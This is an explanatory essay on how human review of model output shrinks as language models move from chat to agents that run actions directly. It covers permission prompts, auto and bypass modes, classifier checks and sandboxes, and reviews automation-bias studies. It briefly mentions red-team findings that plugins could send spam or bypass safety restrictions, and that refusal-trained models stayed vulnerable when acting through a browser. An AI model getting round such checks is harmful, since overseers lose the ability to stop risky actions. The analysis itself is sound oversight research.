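# The human reader as a safeguard when language models move from chat to direct action

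## From chat replies to actions that run by themselves

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products of this kind. Such a model can write a recipe, a letter to a landlord or a command that deletes files, but the text alone does not cook the meal, send the letter or delete the files. *ChatGPT plugins*, the March 2023 post in which OpenAI announced its chatbot's first connections to outside services, says that all a language model can do by itself is "emit text", and that acting on any instructions in that text takes another process.

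In a chat, the model's output goes to a person. The interface displays the reply, and nothing further happens until someone acts on it. The *reader* is the person who sees an output before it has any effect outside the conversation.

Suppose a server is running out of disk space, and its administrator asks a model in a chat to help free some up. The model might write a command that deletes every log file (a program's record of its own activity) older than thirty days. When the administrator reads the command, she may remember that the payment system stores its records in the same folder and that the accountants need a full year of them. She then changes the command to skip those files, pastes it into a terminal and runs it. She might also read carelessly and run the original. In either case, the model only writes the command, and no files are deleted until she runs it.

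### How text becomes an action

A *tool call* is structured output that software carries out, such as running a command or sending an email. The developer of an application gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. The model's output can then contain a tool's name and a set of inputs in a fixed format instead of prose. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers, explains that the model emits a structured request, other software runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. A program, rather than a human reader, now acts on the model's text, and it can run a command without understanding what the command is for.

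With the disk-space request, the steps go like this:

1. The application sends the model the administrator's request, together with a description of a tool that runs commands on the server.
2. The model's output is a tool call with a command that reports how full each disk is.
3. The application runs the command and adds the report to the conversation.
4. The model receives the longer conversation and produces another tool call, perhaps to list the largest folders, and after that one to delete the old logs.
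5. The loop ends when the output is an ordinary reply with no tool call in it, such as a note that the server now has 40 gigabytes free.

An *agent* is a language model run in a loop in which it makes tool calls and sees their results. People long disagreed about what the word meant. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) recalled gathering 211 definitions from people on Twitter before he settled on defining an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He rejected the business use of the word to mean software that replaces a member of staff.

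Some tools run on the model provider's own machines. Anthropic's servers, for example, can run several web searches or execute code before any response reaches the application that sent the request. By the time a person sees the output, these actions have already happened. This is *direct execution*, in which an output takes effect as code, a click, a message or a transaction without a person reading it first.

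### Prompts and modes

Software can also pause before executing a tool call and show a *permission prompt*, a request for a person to approve that one action. The administrator sees the deletion command and can allow or refuse it. She can still read the command and notice the payment records, but it is ready to run as written, and accepting it now takes less effort than changing it.

A single click can also approve more than the command on the screen. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users of the coding agent Codex can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. If they choose the second option, later commands of that type run directly, without the user seeing them first.

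According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the software around the model enforces permission rules, so the pause does not depend on the model. Writing "ask me before deleting anything" in the request affects what the model attempts but not what the software allows.

An *auto-approve mode* is a setting in which an agent's actions run without a person approving each one, with or without an automatic check. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the reference page for Claude Code, lists several settings, and the disk-space request fares differently under each:

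- In manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, so the administrator sees the deletion first.
- In accept-edits mode, file edits and common file commands, deletion included, run without a prompt inside the project's working folder. Deleting server logs stored elsewhere still brings one up.
- In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, checks actions in the person's place and blocks those it rates as dangerous.
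- In bypass mode, there is neither a person nor a classifier. A prompt remains for the most dangerous deletions, and the user can switch that off too.

The automatic check relies on the information available to it. When auto mode first came out, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier may let a risky action through if the user's intent is ambiguous or if the model lacks context about the user's systems. The request "Free some disk space" has both problems. It does not say which files matter, and nothing in the conversation mentions that the accountants need the payment records.

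Actions can also run directly when prompts are left on. Coding agents often work inside a sandbox, a restricted area where commands can reach only certain files and have no network access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the default arrangement in Codex. The agent can read files, edit within a set folder and run local commands without asking, and a prompt appears only when an action would cross the sandbox boundary. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of use within OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. For those actions, the sandbox provided the protection, and no person was reading them in any mode.

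### From ChatGPT to auto-approval as a default

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and it reached a million in five days. OpenAI (2022) presented the product as a conversation, and the first sample in the announcement shows a user asking about code that does not work as expected. The user had to copy any code from the reply into the program by hand.

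Plugins followed on 23 March 2023. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new plugins will deliver real-time stats* reported that ChatGPT would be able to book a flight or order a takeaway on the user's behalf. OpenAI's own two plugins were a web browser that could fetch pages but not submit forms, and a code interpreter that ran in a sandbox with no internet access. Plugins from other companies, including Expedia, Instacart and Zapier, connected ChatGPT to outside services. Before the launch, OpenAI had asked testers to look for ways to misuse the system, and they found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent and spam emails or bypass safety restrictions.

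Later in 2023 OpenAI let developers use tool calls, which it named function calling, in their own applications. *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described what developers could now connect, from sending email to help with cyberattacks. It also quoted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wanted a ban on powerful autonomous systems that can act in the world "unless proven safe".

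Agents became ordinary products in 2025. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which operates a real web browser, as Willison notes. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex edited files and ran commands on developers' own machines, and some people began vibe coding, which means building software with a model and accepting its code without reading it. OpenClaw, a free agent that runs on the user's computer, followed in November. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, describes it as most useful when it has complete access to someone's digital life and says it manages the inbox and calendar, runs programs, and acts without being asked.

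In early 2026 Claude Code still asked by default before every file write and every command. Users who found this tiresome could set up a sandbox or remove the prompts with a startup option whose name begins with "dangerously". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) says a third choice, auto mode, was added because people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue. Auto mode appeared in March 2026 as a research preview that users had to turn on, and the default did not change. In April OpenAI released Auto-review, a counterpart for Codex in which a separate agent decides on actions that cross the sandbox boundary.

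*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 7 August, announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from the 14th unless the user had set a different default. Hall (2026) reported on the 14th, in the 9to5Mac notice *PSA*, that the change had taken effect. Enterprise customers and those who reach Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in then. Anthropic's reference page has since listed auto mode as the default for interactive sessions on every plan and provider, and a 22 October update to the August announcement extended it to most Claude apps, starting the following week. Willison (2026) saw the August decision as a sign of Anthropic's confidence, and recalled its staff telling him in July that almost everyone at the company worked this way.

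If a person installs Claude Code today and keeps the default settings, it runs actions directly, with an automatic check. In March, users had to opt in to this.

### One window for answers and actions

Direct execution has spread well beyond programmers' tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025 and records 45 pieces of information about each. It includes only agents that could make at least three tool calls on their own and change things on a computer, which rules out chatbots that only converse. Developers released 24 of the 30, or gave them major agentic features, in 2024 and 2025. Twelve are chat applications with tools attached, thirteen are platforms for automating business tasks, and five work mainly through a browser or the screen of a device.

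The Index grades autonomy by what is left for the user to do, from level 1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user watches. ChatGPT Agent uses the same interface for passive questions and answers at level 1 and autonomous actions on websites at level 4. Staufer and colleagues point out that users may not foresee which requests will set off real actions. A question about flight prices and an instruction to book a flight go into the same box. OpenAI does require the user's approval at sensitive steps such as a checkout, so a reader is present for some steps of the task but not others.

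Other products leave less room for human involvement. Browser agents tend to ask the user only before logging in or paying. Two of the five, Perplexity's Comet and the agent from the company Browser Use, give the user no way to take part once the task is under way. On six of the business platforms, an event such as a new email can start an agent without anyone typing a request, and the agent then works with no human involvement, so nobody is reading as it acts.

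These counts come from public documents and correspondence with developers. The researchers did not test the agents, and they found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, so some products may have undocumented approval steps. The Index also predates auto mode. At that time Claude Code, one of the twelve chat applications in the Index, still prompted users to approve every command.

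### What the reader may have contributed

Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, for example by using malicious code a model wrote, while agents can cause harm directly. When harm depends on someone acting on a chatbot's reply, that person has a chance to reject it first. Some of the safety that people credited to chat models may therefore have come from readers who didn't act on harmful replies.

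In a hypothetical example, a model proposes a harmful deletion in one of every hundred requests to free up disk space, and administrators catch nine in ten of these. One request in a thousand then ends in lost data. Without the administrators' review, the same model would cause data loss in one request in a hundred, so its record in chat would understate the risk of letting it act directly by a factor of ten.

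Two questions remain: what is lost when outputs take effect without a human reader, and did the models' record in chat make the models themselves seem safer than they were?

On a rival view, readers checked little even in chat. If administrators caught only one bad deletion in ten, the chat figure was already nine in a thousand, and removing the administrators raises it only to ten. An automatic check that caught more than one in ten would be an improvement. When OpenAI launched plugins in 2023, it was worried about overreliance, where people trust a model's answers more than they should. More recent support comes from permission prompts. Anthropic argues that an approval rate of 97% suggests many users click by reflex, and Trębacz and colleagues write that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences because they are tired or lack expertise.

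Both companies offer these observations as reasons for a product that replaces the approval prompt. Careful people would also have a high approval rate if nearly every command were harmless, and Anthropic accepts that most commands probably are. An administrator facing her fiftieth prompt of the afternoon is also in a different position from one who has to copy a command out of a chat window and run it herself. If people review prompts poorly, it is more plausible that they review commands in chat poorly too, but this does not prove that they do.

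## What a person does between a model's advice and its effect

Several groups have argued that a language model becomes more dangerous when its output affects the world without a person intervening. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) use "directness of impact" to mean the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening. They count it among four features that make a system more agentic. The others are working out for itself how to reach a goal, pursuing a measurable objective, and planning over long periods. In their example of a literature review, someone using a search engine types the queries, chooses the papers and writes the text, while a more agentic system takes the topic and finds the papers itself.

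When OpenAI launched plugins, it similarly acknowledged a risk of "harmful or unintended actions" and said a model's mistakes might do damage in areas a chatbot could not reach before. The first issue of the AI Safety Newsletter objected that plugins would give future autonomous systems easy access to the real world. It also noted that Anthropic connected its own model to Zapier about a week after OpenAI's launch, which let the model act in more than 5,000 apps.

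The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) makes the argument most directly. It says that agents act autonomously, "making it harder for humans to intervene before failures cause harm", whereas other systems only produce text or images for people to review. This contrast assumes that people review the text. The report also cites early evidence that relying on AI tools encourages automation bias, a tendency to trust AI outputs without enough scrutiny. It notes that systematic evaluations of agents' reliability are few and lack common standards, so the argument rests more on how agents work than on measured differences in harm.

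Whether the argument holds depends on what the person does. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine reasons a lawmaker might put a person into an automated decision. Some, such as protecting jobs or respecting the dignity of the people affected, have little to do with preventing accidents. Others apply quite well to someone reading a chat, although the article is mostly about institutions such as hospitals and welfare agencies. Crootof and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether the person is improving the system unless someone has said what she is there to do.

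### Seven functions of the reader

Much of what a chatbot writes leads to no action, because the reader first decides whether to act on it. Suppose an employee comes out of a bad meeting and asks a model to write her resignation letter. The letter is good, but after lunch she decides to stay and doesn't send it. She has avoided the harm without having to catch a mistake in the letter. If an agent with access to her email treats "write my resignation to Maria" as an instruction to send the letter, she has to notice in time to stop it.

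People also check the outputs they do want to use. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a design for software that runs a model's actions, gives the example of an important email to one's boss. The user normally confirms the recipient and the text before clicking "Send". An assistant that sends email by itself might deliver something sensitive to the wrong person, and the user would find out afterwards.

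Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of benefit fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not monitor, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not answer. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong when no person took part, compared with 44% when a human reviewer did.

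Those reviewers may have caught most of the false accusations, even though 44% of the accusations they upheld were false. If 93 of every 100 accusations were false and reviewers upheld all seven true ones, they would have upheld five or six false ones and rejected about 87, or 94% of the false accusations. This assumes that both groups of cases had the same mix of true and false accusations, which may not be so. But when most of what reviewers receive is wrong, they can catch nearly all the errors and still let through enough to make up a large share of what they approve.

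Advice can also be sound in general but wrong for the case at hand, so the reader adapts it. Crootof and colleagues describe a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions would adjust the estimate or change the treatment, using a fact the program lacks. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) likewise notes that people often give agents incomplete instructions, and that an agent without the context can take the wrong action.

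People act slowly, which can limit the damage from bad advice. An administrator who follows a chatbot's instructions to update ten servers by hand may see the website go down after the first and leave the other nine alone. A program could update all ten before anyone looked at the website. Crootof and colleagues call this a friction role and suggest that regulators could slow high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls for agent software to keep planning and action far enough apart that unsafe decisions can still be "checked, delayed, or blocked". A timer can add the delay without a person, but it helps little unless someone or something checks the results in the meantime.

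The effect of a chatbot's advice is limited by what the person following it can do. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a junior bookkeeper to pay an invoice for £40,000, and her bank login allows payments of up to £1,000. She has to ask a manager, who then becomes a second reader. An agent has whatever access its operator gave it, so if it uses the finance department's main login, the £1,000 limit no longer applies. Software can restore such limits, and this may be the easiest of the reader's functions to replace. Patil and colleagues suggest, for instance, letting a model read email but not send it.

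The reader is usually also responsible for the result. A doctor who uses advisory software keeps the authority to make the final decision and, as Crootof and colleagues describe it, the legal and moral responsibility for it. Someone who could lose her licence over a mistake has a reason to read the advice carefully. An AI agent faces no such risk, and *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* notes that existing law does not hold agents formally accountable. Chan and colleagues insist that people remain responsible, however much of the work the system does.

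Holding a person responsible improves safety only if that person can affect the outcome. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for someone who absorbs the blame without having had real control. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that arrangements that include a person often fail for reasons outside that person's control, and that the law should avoid making the person a scapegoat.

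The person who follows a reply is often the first to learn that it was wrong, and she can report the fault to the developer. If a command from a chatbot breaks the administrator's website, she can rate the reply as bad or write to the company, which may help the developer make such commands rarer. None of the nine roles in *Humans in the Loop* covers such reports. Patil and colleagues come closest when they raise the concern that feedback from automated systems arrives late. An assistant may query a database, browse the web and filter notifications before it sends an email, but the user sees only the email. She can report that the email was wrong but not which step went wrong. A complete log of the assistant's actions would help if someone read it.

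### A formula for the chain

A short calculation can combine the choice to act with the check. It needs four quantities:

- *p* is the share of a model's outputs that would do harm if someone carried them out as written.
- *a* is the share of those harmful outputs that the person sets out to act on.
- *d* is the person's catch rate, the share of the harmful outputs she sets out to act on that she stops or corrects in time.
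- *c* is the catch rate of an automatic check, and is zero if there is no check.

In chat, the harm per output is *p* × *a* × (1 − *d*). The factor *a* × (1 − *d*), called the *pass-through rate*, is the share of harmful outputs that a person acts on without catching the fault. Under direct execution, the harm per output is *p* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose that one output in 1,000 would do harm if acted on, and that people set out to act on half of these harmful outputs but catch half of those first. The pass-through rate is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so chat produces 0.25 harms per 1,000 outputs, while direct execution without a check produces one. The table varies the other invented figures and keeps *p* at one in 1,000.

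| Arrangement | Harmful outputs acted on | Of these, caught | Harms per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, as in the example | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Chat, person acts on everything | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Chat, person acts on everything and reads carelessly | 100% | 10% | 0.9 |
| Direct execution, no check | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Direct execution, automatic check | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Direct execution, better automatic check | 100% | 75% | 0.25 |

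In the example, an automatic check that catches 50% of bad outputs, the same share as the reader, still leaves twice as much harm as chat, because direct execution also carries out bad outputs that nobody would have used. The two do equal harm when the check's catch rate is *c* = 1 − *a* × (1 − *d*), which is 75% here.

How much of this credit the reader deserves is debatable. People ask chatbots about many things out of curiosity that they would never ask an agent to do, so a low *a* may mostly reflect what people use chat for, rather than their caution. For a task that the user wants done either way, *a* is close to one, and the automatic check only has to catch bad outputs as well as the reader does.

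Acting faster raises the expected number of harms in a given time. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions in the time a person needs to read one reply and act on it. With no check and the same *p*, the expected number of harms over that time is 0.3, which is 1,200 times the 0.00025 expected in chat. The chance that at least one of the 300 actions does harm is about 26%. An automatic check would have to catch more than 99.9% of harmful actions to bring the expected number down to the level of chat.

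This comparison probably overstates the risk of agents relative to chat. Many of the 300 actions only read a file or list a folder's contents, so *p* is likely to be much lower for an action than for a chat reply. A single reply can also contain a dozen commands. Counting harms per completed task would be fairer. The number of steps would then matter less, but total harm could still grow, because people hand over more tasks when each one takes less of their time.

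### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts a harm that someone reverses within a minute the same as a permanent one. Patil and colleagues base their design on this difference. They argue that people find it hard to judge code by reading it and much easier to judge the result, so in many cases the check should come after the action. This is safe only if the software can undo actions. It might copy an email before deleting it, or save a system's state at intervals so that the user can restore it. If people notice and undo a share *u* of harmful actions before any lasting damage, the harm under direct execution falls to *p* × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *u*). In the example without an automatic check, undoing three quarters of the harmful actions would reduce the harm under direct execution to the same level as in chat, if nobody undid anything in chat.

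Some actions cannot be undone. For example, nobody can recall an email after a short time has passed. For such cases, Patil and colleagues propose limiting in advance what the model can access or change. Even when an action can be reversed, the reversal can come too late to prevent harm. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2017 news report that Michigan reversed 44,000 fraud findings and refunded $21 million, but the state had already taken the money.

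Harms also differ in size. Patil and colleagues remark that a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not want a model to have any access to their bank account. Suppose a model produces ten harmful outputs, nine that would cost £10 each and one that would cost £10,000. A reader who catches only the expensive one catches 10% of the harmful outputs but prevents 99% of the loss. If people read more carefully when the stakes are high, their average catch rate understates how much loss they prevent. An automatic check that catches more of the outputs could still prevent less loss if it missed the expensive one.

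The formula treats outputs as separate events, but an agent builds on its own earlier results. If it mistakenly labels a folder as old backups at step three, the twenty deletions that follow may all look correct. Jing and colleagues describe unsafe sequences of tool calls in which each call looks harmless on its own. Bengio and colleagues report that failure rates rise on longer tasks, and that errors can spread between agents that work together, though there is little evidence of this from systems in real use. A person who copies commands across one at a time at least sees each result before running the next command.

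Harm can also build up across many users. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. A human reader might not have prevented this, because each proposed rent could look ordinary to the landlord who received it.

The formula also ignores the harm people cause by carrying out good advice incorrectly, such as by mistyping a command or running it on the wrong machine. In the example, if people caused harm by mishandling just 1.5 of every 1,000 harmless instructions they acted on, they would add about 0.75 harms per 1,000 outputs, and chat would be no safer than direct execution. People can also act on bad information. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, staff exposed the reactor core after instruments showed a valve as closed when it was open. Crootof and colleagues blame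 the way the people and the machinery worked together, including an instrument panel that did not show whether water covered the core. A reader who sees only a command and a button may also lack the information needed to act safely.

Finally, the formula uses the same *p* for chat and for direct execution, but tools may change it. They may lower *p*, since a model that receives an error message can correct its next command, and OpenAI hoped that plugins would reduce invented facts by letting ChatGPT look things up. They may also raise it. Jing and colleagues cite research in which models trained to refuse harmful requests remained vulnerable when they acted through a browser. If *p* rose from one in 1,000 to four in 1,000 when the model received tools, direct execution without a check would produce 16 times as much harm per output as chat. Removing the reader would account for a factor of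 four, and the increase in *p* for the other factor of four.

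## How often readers catch a model's errors

The catch rate *d* in the formula for harm in chat was a made-up number. Researchers have measured real catch rates, though mostly for wrong answers rather than dangerous ones. Readers in their experiments caught about a fifth to roughly half of the errors.

### Suspecting, checking and acting

To catch an error, a reader has to suspect that the output may be wrong, find out whether it is, and then act on what she finds. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of people using AI tools to complete tasks, and calls these steps scepticism, verification and reliance.

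The administrator with the full disk could fail at any of these steps. She might never wonder which files the command deletes. If she does, she might list the files but not recognise the payment records by their names. Even if she recognises them, she might run the command anyway because the server is about to stop working.

The share of faulty outputs that readers catch is the product of their success rates at each step. Suppose readers suspect half of all faulty outputs, their checks expose the fault in 80% of those, and they act on 90% of the faults they find. They then catch 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36% of faulty outputs, even though they are good at checking. This calculation leaves out readers who reject outputs on a hunch, which catches some faults but also discards some good outputs.

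Suspicion may well be the weakest step. Blanchard and colleagues cite research suggesting that people in a cooperative conversation seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. But few experiments measure suspicion directly. Of the 18 studies in the review's table, two examine scepticism and six examine verification, while nearly all record whether people relied on the answer. A record of reliance doesn't show whether people who followed bad advice never doubted it or doubted it and gave up.

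The wording of a reply affects whether people check it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave bilingual participants difficult geography questions with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants could rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on confidently worded openings about 65% of the time. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, worded an answer that confidently, the answer was wrong about 15% of the time.

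For each language, Rathi and colleagues multiply how often GPT-4o is wrong when it sounds sure by how often people rely on it when it sounds sure. They estimate that people would rely on a wrong answer in nearly 10% of these cases. This assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones, which is reasonable for this experiment because participants never saw the answers. Someone who reads the whole reply might notice that a wrong answer looks odd.

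### Sensitivity, thresholds and rare faults

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out something important from background noise. It distinguishes two reasons a reader may miss a fault. She may be unable to tell faulty outputs from sound ones, or she may tell them apart fairly well but be reluctant to object.

In this theory, each output gives the reader an impression of how wrong it looks. Faulty outputs look worse on average, but some sound outputs look worse than some faulty ones. The reader objects when her impression passes a threshold. Her *hit rate*, *H*, is the share of faulty outputs she objects to, and her *false-alarm rate*, *F*, is the share of sound outputs she objects to. Her *sensitivity* is

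*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this formula to people trying to tell AI teammates from human ones. A reader with a sensitivity of zero objects to sound outputs as often as to faulty ones. Despite the similar symbols, *d′* is not the catch rate *d*, which corresponds to *H*.

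Suppose a reader objects to 84% of faulty outputs and 16% of sound ones. Her sensitivity is 1 − (−1) = 2. If half of the outputs are faulty, no other threshold would reduce her total mistakes.

If only one output in 100 is faulty and she keeps the same threshold, then in 1,000 outputs she catches eight of the ten faults and objects to about 157 sound outputs. She can make far fewer mistakes in total by objecting only when an output looks so wrong that faulty outputs are at least 99 times as likely as sound ones to look that way. She then objects to only about one sound output in 2,000, but she catches only about 10% of the faults. Her sensitivity is still 2. She misses more faults because she has adopted a stricter threshold, which reduces her total mistakes when faults are rare.

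The calculation treats a missed fault and a needless objection as equally bad. If a missed fault is instead 99 times as bad, the original threshold becomes the best one again. The reader then has to accept about 19 needless objections for every fault she catches, and many people would probably lose patience.

Experiments usually contain a far higher share of faults than ordinary work does, because researchers would otherwise need huge numbers of cases. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) examined how radiologists are affected when half the mammograms they read come from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, only a few women per thousand have cancer. If readers become less willing to flag a case when faults are rare, as the theory predicts, catch rates from these experiments will overstate the share of faults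 readers catch in ordinary work.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Researchers studied automation bias (too much trust in a machine's advice) long before language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in medicine.

Sánchez considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest measurement. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers were simulating it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

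When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the inexperienced, from 81.3% to 24.8% among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. Even the most experienced group therefore rated more than half of these mammograms incorrectly.

Sánchez warns against applying these figures to real screening. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

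People can also miss a problem because a machine does not flag it. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test with errors. Chat users could similarly miss a problem when a reply omits a warning, since there is no false statement to question.

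The source of the advice may matter less than the term "automation bias" suggests. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice but attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Sánchez thinks that a language model's fluent prose might make people even more likely to accept bad advice, but found no direct test of this.

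### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested people with puzzles in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants answered seven such puzzles, and most could ask an assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Shaw and Nave pooled three experiments with 1,372 participants in total.

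In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the assistant and 121 did not. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time.

That figure makes people look more gullible than they were, because many of them would have given the assistant's wrong answer anyway. People without the assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 31.5% right when it was faulty and 71.0% when it was accurate. The faulty assistant therefore lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. Some of those who followed it had probably already thought of the same answer, and they would have needed to solve the puzzle themselves to catch the error.

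People who had the assistant averaged about 51% correct overall, against 46% for those without it, even though the assistant was wrong about half the time. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary of the research, says that deferring to AI can be entirely rational when the AI is more accurate than the person. But someone who defers because the model is usually right provides no protection when it is wrong.

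People with the assistant were also more confident in their answers, by 11.7 points on a 100-point scale. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of faulty answers rose, so it was a poor guide to whether something was wrong.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The table shows how often people who consulted the assistant rejected its answer. Counting a rejection as an objection gives a rough sensitivity for each group.

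| Experiment and condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with assistant | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.6 |
| Second, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.2 |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.1 |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| Third, pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.2 |

Under time pressure, people rejected right answers about as often as wrong ones. Their sensitivity to the difference was −0.1, which is best read as zero because some of the rejections may only mean that they ran out of time on the puzzle.

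With pay and feedback, people rejected wrong answers more than twice as often, and right answers less often. They had become better at telling the two apart, since greater suspicion alone would have made them reject more of both. The experiment doesn't show whether the pay or the feedback caused the improvement. Users in an ordinary chat get no immediate feedback on whether the answers they accept are correct.

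The faulty assistant substantially lowered accuracy, even among people given pay and feedback. They got 64.2% right on a puzzle without the assistant and 45.5% right when the available assistant was faulty. Without pay or feedback, the figures were 42.4% and 30.7%. People given pay and feedback did better in every condition, but their accuracy fell by more percentage points with the faulty assistant because they had more correct answers to lose.

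### Physicians with flawed advice

Diagnosis is closer than puzzle-solving to work with real consequences, and physicians have far more relevant knowledge than most people solving puzzles. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a registered trial in Pakistan that measured automation bias among physicians using GPT-4o. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the model's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

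*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

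These averages include three cases in which the second group also had sound advice. If that group did as well on those cases as the first group did, it got about 62% of the flawed cases right. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted the model. If the others were right as often as physicians with sound advice, those who consulted it were right on about half of the flawed cases. This rough estimate is much higher than the 20% in the first puzzle experiment.

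Sánchez points out that every physician in the trial had received the training, so the trial can't show whether training helped. It shows only that trained physicians still made mistakes because of bad advice.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 follow-up, tested a way to help physicians judge which of a model's recommendations to doubt. The trial gave 72 physicians, all trained in AI, recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which again contained deliberate errors. Physicians in the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, to set their general expectations. They also saw a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. These physicians scored significantly higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

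The traffic light is an automatic check, although it leaves the decision to the physician. If she rejects a bad recommendation because the light is red, she has relied on the three models to detect the error. A program could use the same ratings to block an action when no person is present, though it could not examine the patient or ask further questions.

Physicians can also reject good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues did not establish why access helped so little, but one explanation they proposed is that the physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. A reader who does this will also stop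 some harmful outputs, but will lose much of the model's help.

### Planted errors in everyday tasks

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, observed 77 people using a version of GPT-4 for three tasks. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The model gave a wrong survival ranking, altered 11 facts from the article, and supplied 20 false details about the trip, such as incorrect admission prices. A browser extension recorded participants' clicks, scrolling, pasting and typing.

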